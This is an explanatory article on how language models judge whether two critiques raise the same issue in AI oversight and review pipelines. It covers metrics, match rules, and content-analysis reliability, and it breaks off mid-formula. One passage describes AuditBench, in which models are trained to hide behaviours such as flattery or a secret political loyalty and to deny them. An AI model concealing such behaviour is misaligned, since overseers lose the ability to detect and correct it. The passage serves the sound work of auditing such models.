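# How reliably language models judge whether two critiques raise the same issue

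## Why do oversight pipelines need to know whether two critiques raise the same issue?

A critique is a statement that a piece of work has a particular problem, such as a program crashing on an empty file or a medical paper drawing its conclusion from too few patients. Scientists write critiques when they review each other's papers, and programmers when they check each other's code. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write them too. To measure how good a model is at this, researchers often count how many previously recorded problems it also finds. To do so, they need to judge whether each of the model's critiques raises the same issue as a recorded one. Researchers increasingly leave that judgement to a language model as well, so many published figures on AI reviewers depend on how well a model makes it.

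### Critiques as an aid to supervision

Much of the interest in AI-written critiques comes from the way developers train chat models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that get high ratings. If the raters overlook a mistake, training can reward it. Scalable oversight refers to attempts to keep the training signal reliable when human supervision is scarce, limited or less capable than the systems under supervision (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026). One such attempt is to have a model point out problems in an answer while a person makes the final decision.

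OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports an experiment on summaries of short texts. Evaluators who saw eight model-written critiques of each model-written summary found 50% more flaws than evaluators who saw none. In other summaries, a person had deliberately planted a subtle but important flaw, which evaluators spotted 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. The research paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), adds that the biggest increase was in minor critiques, though major and critical ones also rose. The 27% and 45% figures depend on matching, because somebody has to decide whether the flaw an evaluator wrote down is the one the summary's author planted.

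Three years later, models were routinely critiquing code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated reviewer that checks every pull request (a proposed change to a body of code) inside OpenAI. By October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. The team built it because AI systems produce more code than people can check thoroughly. People cannot check that many critiques either, so a language model is used as a judge. It receives instructions and some texts, and returns a label or a score, as a human rater would once have done. A judge used as a matcher receives two critiques, sometimes with the work they criticise, and returns a same-issue verdict.

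### From two reviews to a score

Suppose a person and a model each review the same paper. The human review is the reference, and each problem the person raises is a reference critique.

A pipeline begins by splitting both reviews into single critiques. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, define the unit as one criticism of one specific aspect of the paper. They split the human reviews by hand, following the reviewers' own bullet points, paragraph breaks, and markers such as "First" and "Second". Wu (2026), in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, has a model split the reviews but requires it to copy the reviewer's words exactly, since a paraphrase could change how similar the text looks at the next stage. A sentence about a small sample and a missing control group can count as one reference critique or two, and that choice changes every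 percentage calculated later.

The pipeline then pairs each critique from one review with each critique from the other, so five human critiques and eight AI critiques give forty pairs. The number of pairs grows fast. Kim and colleagues ended up with 65,704 pairs from 82 papers, each with up to three human reviewers and three AI reviewers.

For every pair, the matcher then gives a verdict under a match rule, the written definition of what counts as the same issue. Pipelines differ in that definition and in how sure the matcher must be. Wu asks a model to rate similarity from 0 to 1. A human comment counts as the same as an AI comment at 0.65 or above, as partly the same from 0.35, and as missed below that. Partial matches still count as hits. In *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026), the model estimates the probability that two critiques express the same concern, with a cut-off at 0.70. *AI-Assisted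 Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) sets no numerical cut-off and instructs the model to list a pair only when reasonably confident. A low threshold tends to produce false matches (pairs called the same although the match rule makes them different), and a high threshold tends to produce missed matches.

Finally, the pipeline adds up the verdicts. Some designs combine all these steps. The prompt in *Review Arcade* (2026) has a single model split the human review into points, search the AI review for each one, count the matches and compute the score. This takes little compute, but a wrong total could come from bad splitting or bad matching, and finding out which takes extra work.

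### Three uses of the verdict

The simplest use is to check whether a critic found a known flaw, which someone either inserted deliberately or learned of because reviewers found it and developers acted on it. The matcher decides whether the critique describes that flaw. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,000 real pull requests. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) does it with 56 models trained to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit to it. An investigating model questions each one and then makes ten predictions about its hidden behaviour, and another model decides whether any of the ten captures it. Measured entirely by these same-issue verdicts, the success rate was 58.0% with the best investigative tool and 35.5% with ordinary chat alone.

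Researchers also compare two sets of critiques when neither is complete. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's comments on papers in Nature-family journals had a 30.85% overlap with those of a human reviewer, about the same as the 28.58% overlap between two human reviewers. Here a reference critique is only something one reviewer happened to mention, so a failure to match it is much harder to interpret than a failure to find a planted bug.

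A third use is merging duplicates. Wu's tool runs ten AI reviewers on a draft, and each writes five to ten comments, which could leave the reader with up to a hundred comments, some repeating the same complaint. The tool converts each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and adds it to a cluster if it is close enough to the comment that started the cluster. It then ranks the clusters partly by how many reviewers agree. A false match in merging puts a separate problem under another problem's headline and makes the reviewers seem to agree more than they did, whereas a false match against a known flaw credits a critic with finding a flaw it missed.

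### Coverage, precision and F1

Issue coverage is the share of reference issues that at least one of the critic's critiques matches. Many papers call it recall, and some call it hit rate. In a matching pipeline, precision is the share of the critic's critiques that match at least one reference issue. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage), and is low if either of them is low.

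Take an invented machine-learning paper with five reference issues:

- A: it omits a comparison with the best earlier method
- B: it reports only a single training run
- C: its test data overlap with its training data
- D: its abstract claims more than the experiments support
- E: it does not give the settings that others need to repeat the training

An AI reviewer writes eight critiques, and a careful matcher gives these verdicts:

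| AI critique | Matches |
|---|---|
| 1. The strongest published method is missing from the comparison | A |
| 2. All the methods in the comparison are weaker than the best one available | A |
| 3. Without repeated runs, the gain could be luck | B |
| 4. The abstract promises results for all languages, but the tests are in English | D |
| 5. One figure has no axis labels | none |
| 6. The literature review leaves out two relevant papers | none |
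| 7. A step in the proof divides by a quantity that can be zero | none |
| 8. There is no public code | none |

Three of the five issues (A, B and D) have a match, so coverage is 60%. Four of the eight critiques match an issue, so precision is 50%. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 55%.

Critiques 1 and 2 both raise precision but together add only one issue to coverage. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* keeps precision and coverage separate because a critic can repeat one issue and miss the others. If the pipeline merges the two critiques first, seven remain and three of them match, so precision falls to 43% and F1 to 50%, even though the critic's work is the same.

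*More Than Mimicking Reviewers* computes coverage from the matcher's probabilities. Write n for the number of reference issues, M<sub>ij</sub> for the estimated probability that critique i and issue j are the same concern, and τ for the cut-off. Then:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of issues } j \text{ with } M_{ij} \ge \tau \text{ for some critique } i}{n}$$

Coverage counts an issue once if its best-matching critique reaches the cut-off, however many other critiques also reach it. Adding critiques can therefore never lower coverage, and each new one is another chance of a match, real or false. Suppose the matcher wrongly matches critique 8 with issue E because both concern reproducibility. That single error in forty verdicts raises coverage from 60% to 80% and F1 from 55% to 70%. If it instead wrongly matches critique 6 with issue A, precision rises but coverage stays at 60%, because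 A already had a match.

### When people did the matching: CriticGPT

When OpenAI developed CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code, people still made most judgements about whether two critiques raise the same issue. To get bugs whose location they knew, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe it as if they had just caught it in a review. That description became the reference critique. The contractors were also supposed to check that a model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

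Contractors then saw four critiques of the altered code side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated whether each critique pointed out the particular problem described on the form, from 1 (definitely missed) through 4 (unsure) to 7 (definitely included). McAleese and colleagues call this critique-bug inclusion. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that the person who had inserted the bug also compared the critiques, and so could easily tell when one had identified it. However, contractors tended to rate their own bug descriptions more highly than independent raters did. For the evaluation, McAleese and colleagues made sure that nobody rated their own critiques.

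ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around fifty minutes on each review. The model critics' catch rates range from roughly 70% to a little over 80% in a chart. On inserted bugs, raters preferred the model critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier rater had noticed, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of comparisons. The models also invented problems more often than people did, and the critics that invented more bugs were more likely to catch real ones.

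McAleese and colleagues measured how well the raters agreed with each other using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Agreement was highest on the inclusion question, and clearly lower on whether a critique was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or made up a problem. They published the values only as bars in a chart, without numbers, so readers can rank the questions but can't tell exactly how well raters agreed on inclusion. The task was also much easier than comparing two free-form reviews of a scientific paper, because the raters had one concrete bug with a written description in front of them.

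### Handing the matching to models

Researchers had begun replacing human matchers with models before CriticGPT. In 2023, Liang and colleagues used GPT-4 both to extract comments from reviews and to match them. When people checked the results, extraction had an F1 of 96.8%, but matching had only 82.4%. McAleese and colleagues also used GPT-4 instead of contractors to answer the rating questions in some side experiments.

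Pipelines use language models to compare critiques mainly because people would take too long. At thirty seconds a pair, a person would need about 550 hours to judge the 65,704 pairs in Kim and colleagues' study, more than the 469 hours their 45 scientists spent on the entire expert rating. They used GPT-5.4 instead and checked it on 164 pairs that people had labelled. Zeng and colleagues also criticize the older automatic method, which scored a review by how many words it shared with a reference text. Counting shared words can miss a match when two critiques describe one bug in different words, and can report a false match when they describe two bugs in nearly the same words.

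### The same issue is not the same as a correct issue

Judging whether two critiques raise the same issue does not establish whether either is correct. Two reviewers who misread the same table will write matching critiques that are both wrong, while a reviewer who is the only one to notice a real error will write a critique that matches no other.

Kim and colleagues have the best evidence on how often this happens, because their scientists also rated each critique for correctness. Of the AI critiques with a human counterpart, 84.4% were correct, compared with 81.8% of those without one, a difference well within chance. So roughly one in six of the matched critiques was wrong or unclear, even though a human reviewer had made the same point. GPT-5.4 decided which critiques matched, and its mistakes will have blurred the two groups somewhat, but the gap would have to be far larger before a pipeline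 could treat unmatched critiques as wrong. The unmatched critiques did tend to be less important, with the scientists rating 57.6% of the correct ones as highly significant, against 63.5% for the matched.

Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, calls unmatched AI critiques "phantoms". The name is rather unfair, because an audit of 200 of them suggested that many are legitimate concerns the human reviewers had not raised. Others are fabricated or exaggerated, and matching cannot distinguish these from the legitimate ones.

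Judging whether a critique is correct also seems harder than judging whether it matches a known flaw. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three models decided whether a review had caught a known flaw inserted into a paper, and their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. A nearly identical set of three models judged whether other complaints about unaltered papers were valid, with no answer key to check against. Their verdicts correlated at 0.32 to 0.58, even though they had the full paper.

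McAleese and colleagues use "precision" to mean the share of a critic's claims that are true, as do Trębacz and colleagues, but a matching pipeline uses it to mean the share that match. If all of the invented reviewer's critiques except number 6 are correct, its precision is 88% in the first sense and 50% in the second. The second figure counts critique 7 against the reviewer, even though that critique may invalidate the paper's proof. Trębacz and colleagues had the same problem when they tested their code reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed. With more computing time, the reviewer may report something new, and the test cannot show whether that finding is correct without further human input.

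## When do two critiques count as the same issue?

Suppose one reviewer writes that a machine-learning paper has "too few baselines" (existing methods to compare against), and another writes "no comparison with method X". A matcher could reasonably call these the same issue or different issues. The correct answer depends on the rule for what counts as a match, and researchers use rules that differ enough to give opposite answers.

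### One pair under five rules

| Two critiques are the same if... | Verdict on the pair | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| they concern the same topic | same | both are about the methods in the comparison |
| they concern the same place in the paper | same | both send the authors to the same results table |
| they have the same underlying cause | probably same | the authors may have overlooked recent work, which would explain both |
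| one implies the other | different | a paper with twelve baselines can still lack X, and a paper whose only baseline is X has too few |
| fixing one fixes the other | usually different | adding X may still leave too few baselines, and adding three other methods still leaves out X |

A rule that matches critiques by topic is easy to apply, but it can match almost any two complaints about experiments. The prompt in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* excludes such matches by requiring that both critiques make the same specific point.

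Matching critiques by location works well for a misprint or a wrong equation, but poorly for a missing comparison, which has no location in the paper. It can also separate critiques that raise the same issue. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026), which measures how often reviewers of the same paper repeat each other, gives an example in which two reviewers attack the same assumption. One objects that Theorem 1 needs an unrealistic condition, and the other says that an assumption in Section 3 fails for a common type of neural network.

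*EchoReview* (2026), which describes an AI system for reviewing papers, counts two weaknesses as a match if they point to the same "underlying research issue", meaning a fundamental limitation of the research. A separate prompt shortens each weakness to a phrase of three to eight words, such as "Limited dataset diversity" or "Incomplete baseline comparison". Both critiques in the pair would very likely become "Incomplete baseline comparison", and so would a complaint about a missing method Y. The shortening removes the name of the missing method, which the reviewed paper's authors need to act on the critique.

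Rules based on fixes keep that detail. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026), which describes a system that helps authors answer their reviewers, treats requests for comparisons with X and with Y as two issues, because the authors would need to run two experiments. Gusev's two-level rule gives the same result. Critiques share a target if they are about the same element of the paper, such as its set of baselines. Within a target, they raise the same problem only if the authors could answer both with one fix or one reply, and a model that is unsure should keep them separate. "Too few baselines" and "no comparison with method X" share a target but probably not a problem. For reviews from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Gusev measured an overlap of 33.6% by target and 12.0% by problem.

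Even this rule leaves some room for interpretation, because "one reply" is looser than "one fix". Authors could answer both critiques in the pair with one sentence promising a larger comparison, but the experiments might take weeks.

### Exact, partial and related matches

Jin applies the fix test in both directions and gets three kinds of match:

- **Exact:** fixing either critique would fully fix the other.
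- **Partial:** fixing one would fully fix the other, but not the reverse.
- **Related:** the critiques are close in topic but describe different defects.

Exact and partial matches count towards Jin's main scores, and related ones do not.

The label for the baselines pair depends on what the first reviewer meant by "too few baselines", which a matcher can't tell from those three words alone. If the reviewer meant that the paper omits the standard methods, and X is one of them, then fixing that critique requires adding X, but adding X alone is not enough, so the match is partial. If the reviewer only meant that two baselines is a small number, adding any three others would fix the problem. Neither fix then guarantees the other, so the critiques are merely related.

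Jin also describes partial matches in a second, slightly different way, as critiques from the same "issue family" that differ in scope, level of abstraction or what would satisfy the reviewer. For example, "no comparison with X" and "no comparison with Y" fail the fix test in both directions, so they are at most related, but they could easily count as the same family. An AI reviewer would then get credit under the family wording but not under the fix test.

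The worked examples show how small the difference between an exact and a partial match can be. In one, a human reviewer says the paper lacks "stronger baselines" and names two kinds, and the AI reviewer says the paper has only outdated comparisons and no modern methods. Jin labels this pair exact. In another, the human reviewer says the paper compares against only a small number of defence methods, and the AI reviewer says comparisons with recent defence methods are incomplete. Jin labels this pair partial. The fix test alone seems unlikely to produce both labels. When Jin had a model audit a set of matches twice, all six disagreements between the two runs were over whether a match was partial or related.

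The most common matching error in Jin's audits was what Jin calls scope inflation, where one critique makes the same complaint as the other and adds further demands. Suppose a human reviewer asks for more benchmarks (standard tests), and an AI reviewer asks for more benchmarks, statistical tests and an error analysis. Jin's matching system tended to label such pairs exact matches, but they are partial matches, because new benchmarks would satisfy only the human. If both reviewers say only that a validation metric is circular, the match is exact even if the AI reviewer says it at greater length, because there is still only one thing to fix.

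### One broad critique and several narrow ones

Some critiques are broad because they list several problems. A pipeline can split these before matching, as *Paper2Rebuttal* does with a criticism that a method is both slow and inaccurate. Splitting does not help when a critique is broad because it is vague, such as "too few baselines", which names no method.

Suppose a human review contains three critiques, one for each missing comparison with X, Y and Z. An AI reviewer writes one sentence: "The paper leaves out the standard baselines." *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* allows one critique to match several, so this sentence could match all three. Jin allows each critique at most two matches, reasoning that a critique needing more is too broad and should be split. Gusev puts each critique in exactly one group and allows a group only one critique from each review, so the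 sentence could match at most one of the three. If the model grouping the critiques is unsure whether one fix would address both the AI's critique and a human one, it leaves them unmatched.

It also matters which critique is broader. An AI reviewer who writes that a program "may fail on unusual input" has not identified a crash on an empty file. If the human reviewer made the vague remark and the AI reviewer found the crash, the AI's critique is more useful. Jin's partial label covers both cases, but Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*. They compared the reviews that two separate committees had written of the same 298 papers, and a model labelled each pair of critiques as exactly the same, first more specific, second more specific, or partially related. They count the first three labels as "loose" matches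 and do not count partially related critiques as matches. They don't use the direction when they compute overlap, but labels like these could be used to withhold credit for vague critiques.

### Why partial matches cause trouble when merging duplicates

To merge duplicate critiques, a pipeline has to turn verdicts on pairs into groups. Database engineers have a similar task, called entity resolution, when several records may describe the same customer or restaurant. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that entity resolution algorithms generally assume transitivity: if record 1 matches record 2 and record 2 matches record 3, then record 1 matches record 3.

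Exact matches between critiques are transitive under the fix test, but partial matches need not be. Write F(P) for the set of all revisions that would fix critique P. Two critiques P and Q match exactly when F(P) = F(Q), and equality is transitive. Now take three critiques of a paper whose field has two standard baselines, X and Y:

- P: there is no comparison with X
- Q: there is no comparison with Y
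- G: the standard baselines are missing

A revision fixes G only if it adds both methods, so

$$F(G) = F(P) \cap F(Q)$$

Every revision that fixes G therefore fixes both P and Q, so G is a partial match for each. But adding X does not address Y, or vice versa, so P and Q do not match each other even though both match G.

The number of issues depends on how matches are grouped. One common method merges everything that a chain of matches connects, so P, G and Q form a single group. A stricter method requires every member of a group to match every other, which gives two groups, and G could go in either. Wu's tool compares each new comment with the one that started a cluster, so the count can depend on the order in which comments arrive. If G arrives first, P and Q both join it and the tool counts one issue. If P arrives first, G joins it, but Q does not match P and starts a second cluster, so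 the tool counts two issues.

Engineers may also be tempted to assume transitivity because it saves comparisons. If P matches G but not Q, a system that assumes transitivity can infer that G does not match Q without comparing the two, but that inference is wrong here.

Merging along chains is especially risky when the matcher makes mistakes. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) describes three records for restaurants called Sakura Sushi, where chaining merges one in Portland with one in Seattle even though the matcher never compared them directly. On two datasets, chaining cut the F1 score for pairs from 0.540 to 0.000 and from 0.667 to 0.002, because common values linked huge numbers of unrelated records. It did no harm on a small, clean dataset of restaurants. The paper's rule of thumb is that chaining is safe when more than 90% of the matcher's matches are right, and creates giant clusters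 when fewer than half are. Grouping records around a central one avoids giant clusters but leaves some true duplicates apart. A paper has far fewer critiques than a database has records, so the wrongly merged groups would be smaller, but a remark such as "the evaluation is weak" could still link most complaints about the experiments.

Two records either describe the same restaurant or they do not, so if a matcher links record 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 but not 1 to 3, at least one verdict must be wrong. *TransClean* (2025) uses such contradictions to find false matches. The method should also work for critiques under an exact rule, but under a rule that accepts partial matches, P, G and Q form the same pattern even when every verdict is correct.

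Liu and colleagues handle this by using different rules for different tasks. To remove one reviewer's repetitions, they merge only claims that are exactly the same. Between reviewers they accept loose matches, but when these link more than two claims, a model checks the whole group and splits it if the claims do not all raise the same issue. A broad claim that fits several of the resulting groups goes to the one it fits best. Gusev gives a model all the critiques of a paper at once and has it sort them into groups. This avoids contradictions between pairwise verdicts, though the model still has to decide where to put G.

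### The same pairs under different instructions

*Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (Byun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's verdicts depend on the written rule, using scientific hypotheses rather than critiques. The team was studying an AI system that proposes biological explanations for unexpected experimental findings, and wanted to count the different explanations it had produced. Each hypothesis consists of a written explanation and a causal chain. In an invented example of such a chain, a drug blocks a transporter protein, bile acids build up in liver cells, the cells die, and liver enzymes in the blood rise.

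A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, edited the system's hypotheses in four ways. Two of the edits should not affect the mechanism. In one, the model reworded only the explanation, and in the other it also rewrote the chain using other names for the same biological entities. The remaining two edits replaced either the first step, so that the example might begin with an immune reaction instead of a blocked transporter, or one step in the middle. An automatic check compared each edited chain with the original and discarded versions that had changed too much or too little.

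Byun and colleagues then compared three matchers. The first measured word overlap, giving more weight to rare words. The second used embeddings, numerical representations of meaning like those in Wu's tool, and counted two hypotheses as the same if their embeddings were similar enough. The third was a model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which judged each pair three times, once with the hypotheses in reverse order. The majority verdict was used. Under its rubric, the written instructions for judging, two hypotheses with different initiating events were different mechanisms even if the later steps sounded alike. The table shows the share of pairs that each matcher classified as different.

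| Edit | Word overlap | Embeddings | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation reworded | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Explanation and chain reworded | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First step replaced | 0% | 8% | 83% |
| Middle step replaced | 0% | 0% | 13% |

Word overlap and embeddings rarely detected a new first step, probably because the rest of the text stayed the same. Their scores depend on a cut-off, and a stricter one would have caught more of the changes but perhaps treated some paraphrases as different issues. This weakness was hard to see from overall agreement. In a separate comparison, any two of the three methods agreed on 85% to 89% of pairs.

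The team then kept the judge and the pairs fixed and changed only the rubric. When the rubric didn't define a mechanism, the judge labeled 38% of the pairs with a new first step as different. With the full rubric, it labeled 83% of them as different. A step-by-step version used the same definition but had the judge compare the initiating event, the route and the outcome before giving its verdict, which raised the figure to 96%. The judge still labeled every reworded pair as the same under all three rubrics.

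Not all of these percentages are clearly error rates. The full rubric counts a new initiating event as a different mechanism, so the 17% of pairs that the judge called the same are false matches. Without a rubric, the judge called 62% the same, but these are not clearly errors because it was given no definition of "same". It applied a looser definition of a mechanism than the researchers did.

The judge usually called two hypotheses the same when a step in the middle of the chain had been replaced. It called only 13% of those pairs different with the full rubric and 21% with the step-by-step version. It is unclear how many of the other judgments were errors, because the rubric treats hypotheses as different if their routes differ in an essential way but not if they differ only in detail. A replaced middle step is essential in some cases and a detail in others.

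Some verdicts depended on the order of the hypotheses rather than the rule. Reversing the two hypotheses changed seven verdicts under each rubric, or 5.6% of the edited pairs, while repeating a question in the same order changed none. Seven being 5.6% implies about 125 pairs across all four edits, so the gap between 83% and 96% comes from only a handful of pairs. The material came from four proprietary cases, Claude models both wrote the edits and judged them, and no biologists checked whether the edited hypotheses were the same or different.

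### From hypotheses to critiques

The effect of the rubric very probably carries over to critiques, because it has little to do with biology. A matcher asked only whether two critiques raise the same issue also has to supply its own rule for what counts as the same. The experiment cannot show whether that rule would be too loose for critiques, as it was for mechanisms.

The weakness of similarity scores should also apply to critiques, at least in part. Gusev's prompt includes the pair "No comparison with ViewCrafter" and "No comparison with MVSplat360", which differ only in the name of the missing method but need different experiments. The name is a larger share of such a short text than one step is of a long hypothesis, so embeddings may reflect the change more often.

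The perfect results on paraphrases are a poor guide to critiques, where models are likely to miss more matches. An edited hypothesis began as a copy of the original, but two reviewers write independently and may give different evidence for the same complaint.

The result for middle steps may matter less. Two reviewers might both write that a small sample makes a conclusion unsafe, one because the estimate is noisy and the other because the sample leaves out rare cases. Only the middle of the argument differs, and a larger sample could answer both critiques, so a matcher using a fix rule would often be right to call them the same. A change at the start is more serious. If one reviewer says that accuracy looks too high because the test data overlap with the training data, and another says it is because the authors chose their settings on the test data, the authors have two separate problems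 to fix.

Byun and colleagues did not test differences of scope. None of their edits made a specific hypothesis vague or added a second claim to it. Jin, however, found most of the matching errors between critiques that differed in scope. A similar experiment on critiques would need edits that remove the name of a missing method, add another demand, or keep the complaint but change what would fix it.

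## What does content analysis require before a coder is called reliable?

Two people can read the same match rule and still give different verdicts. Social scientists have this problem in content analysis, where coders sort newspaper articles, speeches or advertisements into categories and researchers draw conclusions from the counts. If the coders disagree, the counts may depend on who did the coding. Content analysts therefore have several coders label the same material separately, and they measure the agreement before using the data. A matcher is a coder with two labels, "same" and "different", so these standards apply to it too.

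### What a reliability study needs

Coders first need a codebook, the written instructions for assigning labels. In matching, the codebook is the match rule and any examples given with it. Krippendorff says in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide developed from his textbook on content analysis, that coders should work only from identical written instructions. Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that researchers often break this requirement by adding rules when difficult cases turn up. A similar problem arises when researchers rewrite a matcher's prompt until its verdicts fit a set of labelled pairs, then report agreement on those same pairs.

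The coders must be replaceable, meaning that another team could find similar people and get similar labels. Krippendorff recommends at least three coders, chosen by stated criteria. Researchers may train them but must document the training so that others can repeat it. Artstein and Poesio explain that long-term collaborators are a risky choice because they may agree from knowing the project's purpose rather than from following the instructions. The same risk arises when the people who wrote a match rule test it themselves.

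Coders must also work independently. If they discuss hard cases or settle them by majority vote, their agreement no longer indicates what other coders would do. Asking people to approve or reject the model's verdict would also break this requirement, because the verdict could influence their answer.

Finally, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) say in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that the sample should be random, or close to it, and that its items should be independent of each other. Pairs of critiques are rarely independent because each critique appears in many pairs, so a coder who misreads one critique may get several verdicts wrong.

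The sample must also contain enough of each label. Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff requires at least enough items to expect five chance agreements on every category. If two coders each label 3.5% of pairs "same", they will both choose "same" by chance about once in 800 pairs, so a random sample would need about 4,100 pairs to meet this minimum.

### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

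Krippendorff distinguishes three kinds of reliability:

- **Stability:** a coder gives the same labels when coding the same material again.
- **Reproducibility:** different coders, working independently from the same instructions, give the same labels. Krippendorff also calls this replicability.
- **Accuracy:** the labels agree with a trusted standard.

Researchers can easily test a language model's stability by running it again, as Byun and colleagues did. Even perfect stability is weak evidence of reliability, because a model can misapply the match rule in the same way every time and because two runs of one model are not two independent coders.

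Reproducibility is stronger evidence, and accuracy is stronger still, but measuring accuracy requires a trusted standard, which rarely exists. If researchers had one for all their material, they would not need coders. For critique matching, they can sometimes create a standard for a small test set by editing critiques in controlled ways, much as Byun and colleagues edited hypotheses. The match rule then determines the correct verdict for each pair before anyone labels it.

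Without such a standard, agreement cannot establish validity, meaning that the verdicts are correct and measure what the researcher wants to know. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Suppose the rule counts two critiques as the same issue only if one fix would answer both. Two hurried coders read "no comparison with X" and "no comparison with Y", overlook the different names, and both answer "same", so they agree perfectly on a false match.

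Coders can also agree while applying an unsuitable rule. They could apply a rule that matches critiques by topic with complete consistency, and issue coverage would still credit a critic who named the right topic but missed the actual problem. Disagreement is more informative than agreement because it means that at least one coder is wrong or the rule does not fit the material.

### Agreement on what counts as one critique

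Dividing a review into critiques, which content analysts call unitizing, needs its own reliability test. High agreement on ready-made pairs is no evidence that another person would have divided the reviews the same way.

Krippendorff's measures for this step compare stretches of text. In the simplest one, coders mark the passages relevant to the study. The calculation counts the characters marked by both coders, by only one and by neither, then corrects for chance agreement. Further measures compare the labels coders gave to overlapping passages. For reviews, the simplest measure could show whether coders agree on which sentences are criticism and which are summary or praise.

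A measure that compares only which characters coders marked would miss disagreement about where one critique ends and the next begins, which matters a great deal in matching. If two coders mark the same sentence about a small sample and a missing control group, one as a single critique and the other as two, the measure records no disagreement, even though the second coder has produced an extra reference issue. A study of matching should therefore also report how often coders put the boundaries in the same places, or at least how many critiques each coder found per review.

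### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two coders give the same label:

$$A_o = \frac{\text{number of items with the same label from both coders}}{\text{number of items}}$$

Two coders would agree on some items even if they guessed. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which Meg and Owen label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Meg uses the label 1 twice and Owen uses it four times. Two people who assigned labels at random with those frequencies would agree on 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 56% of items, so Meg and Owen's 60% is hardly better than guessing.

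Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved, as a share of the agreement beyond chance that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}, \qquad A_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Here p<sub>1k</sub> and p<sub>2k</sub> are the shares of items that the first and second coder label k, and A<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For Meg and Owen it is (0.60 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 0.09.

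Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead. D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

With two coders, two labels and no missing data, this becomes

$$\alpha = 1 - (n-1)\,\frac{d}{n_0\,n_1}$$

where d is the number of items on which the coders disagree, n is the total number of labels (twice the number of items), and n<sub>0</sub> and n<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of each label. Meg and Owen disagree on four items and use fourteen 0s and six 1s, so alpha is 1 − 19 × 4 ÷ (14 × 6), or 0.095.

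Kappa estimates chance agreement from each coder's own label frequencies, while alpha combines the labels of all the coders. Hayes and Krippendorff object that this makes kappa too high when coders disagree systematically. If one coder says "same" far more often than the other, the expected agreement falls, and kappa rises for a given observed agreement. Artstein and Poesio also prefer combined frequencies for measuring reproducibility, because future coders will be different people, but they add that the difference is usually small in practice.

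Alpha also works with any number of coders, with missing labels and with ordered labels. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five coders rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles about a political candidate from 0 (sure loser) to 3 (likely winner). Alpha was 0.48 when all disagreements counted equally, and 0.76 when disagreements between neighbouring ratings counted less than those between distant ones. Graded match labels, such as Jin's exact, partial and related, involve the same choice. A study that uses such labels should state how much each kind of disagreement counts, because that choice alone can make the labels look reliable or unreliable.

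### When few pairs match

Most pairs of critiques from two reviews concern different problems, so "same" is usually a rare label. Suppose a model and a person each judge 1,000 pairs:

| | Person: same | Person: different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: same | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Model: different | 10 | 950 | 960 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

They agree on 970 pairs, or 97%. For kappa, the expected agreement is

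$$A_e = 0.04 \times 0.03 + 0.96 \times 0.97 = 0.9324$$

and therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.97 - 0.9324}{1 - 0.9324} \approx 0.56$$

Alpha is also 0.56. If the person's verdicts are correct, half of the model's 40 matches are false, and the model missed a third of the 30 true matches.

A matcher that always answered "different" would also agree with the person on 970 pairs. It would never find a match and its kappa would be 0, but its percent agreement would be 97%, the same as the model's.

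Some statisticians regard the combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox, and object that kappa is too harsh when one label is rare. Artstein and Poesio defend the low value. When nearly all items belong to one category, coders can agree often without being able to tell the categories apart, so the real test is whether they agree on the rare one. If δ is the share of items that both coders give the rare label, and ε is half the share on which they disagree, kappa is roughly

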